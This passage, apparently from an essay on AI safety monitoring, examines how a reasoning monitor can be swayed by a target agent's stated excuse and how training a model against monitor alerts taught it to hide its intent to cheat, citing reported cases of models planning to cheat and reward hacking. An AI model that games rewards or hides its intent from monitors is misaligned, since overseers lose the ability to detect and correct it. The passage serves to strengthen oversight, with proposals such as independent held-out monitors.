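This was one incident, and the figures don't show how often the monitor would have flagged harmless actions without the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would also discard useful evidence. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often stated plainly in their reasoning that they intended to cheat. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without, and investigate whenever either raises an alarm. The second monitor could use the same weights as the first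 and still make different errors, because it would not have read the target's excuse.

OpenAI's reviewer reads the agent's reasoning and has the same context, which exposes it to the same danger. The network logs are less vulnerable because they contain no argument for the action.

### Training the target around its monitor

A monitor's errors can also become less independent of the target after both models are built, if developers train the target using the monitor's alerts. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for bad intentions in its reasoning didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to hide its intent. Separate weights don't prevent this, because the target learns from the penalty what the monitor detects.

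Anthropic has a separate monitor that searches training data for reward hacking, and reports that it doesn't train its models against that monitor. Developers who only use a monitor's alerts to guide their decisions can still select for misbehaviour it misses, though more weakly than if they trained against it. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company tracks alerts during reinforcement learning and uses them in deciding whether to continue or modify a training run. Suppose developers try 20 versions of a training method and keep the one that produces the fewest alerts. They may have chosen the version that misbehaves least, or the one whose misbehaviour the monitor is worst at detecting. They could check by keeping a second monitor out of all such decisions and running it only on the version they chose, provided it can detect misbehaviour the first one misses.
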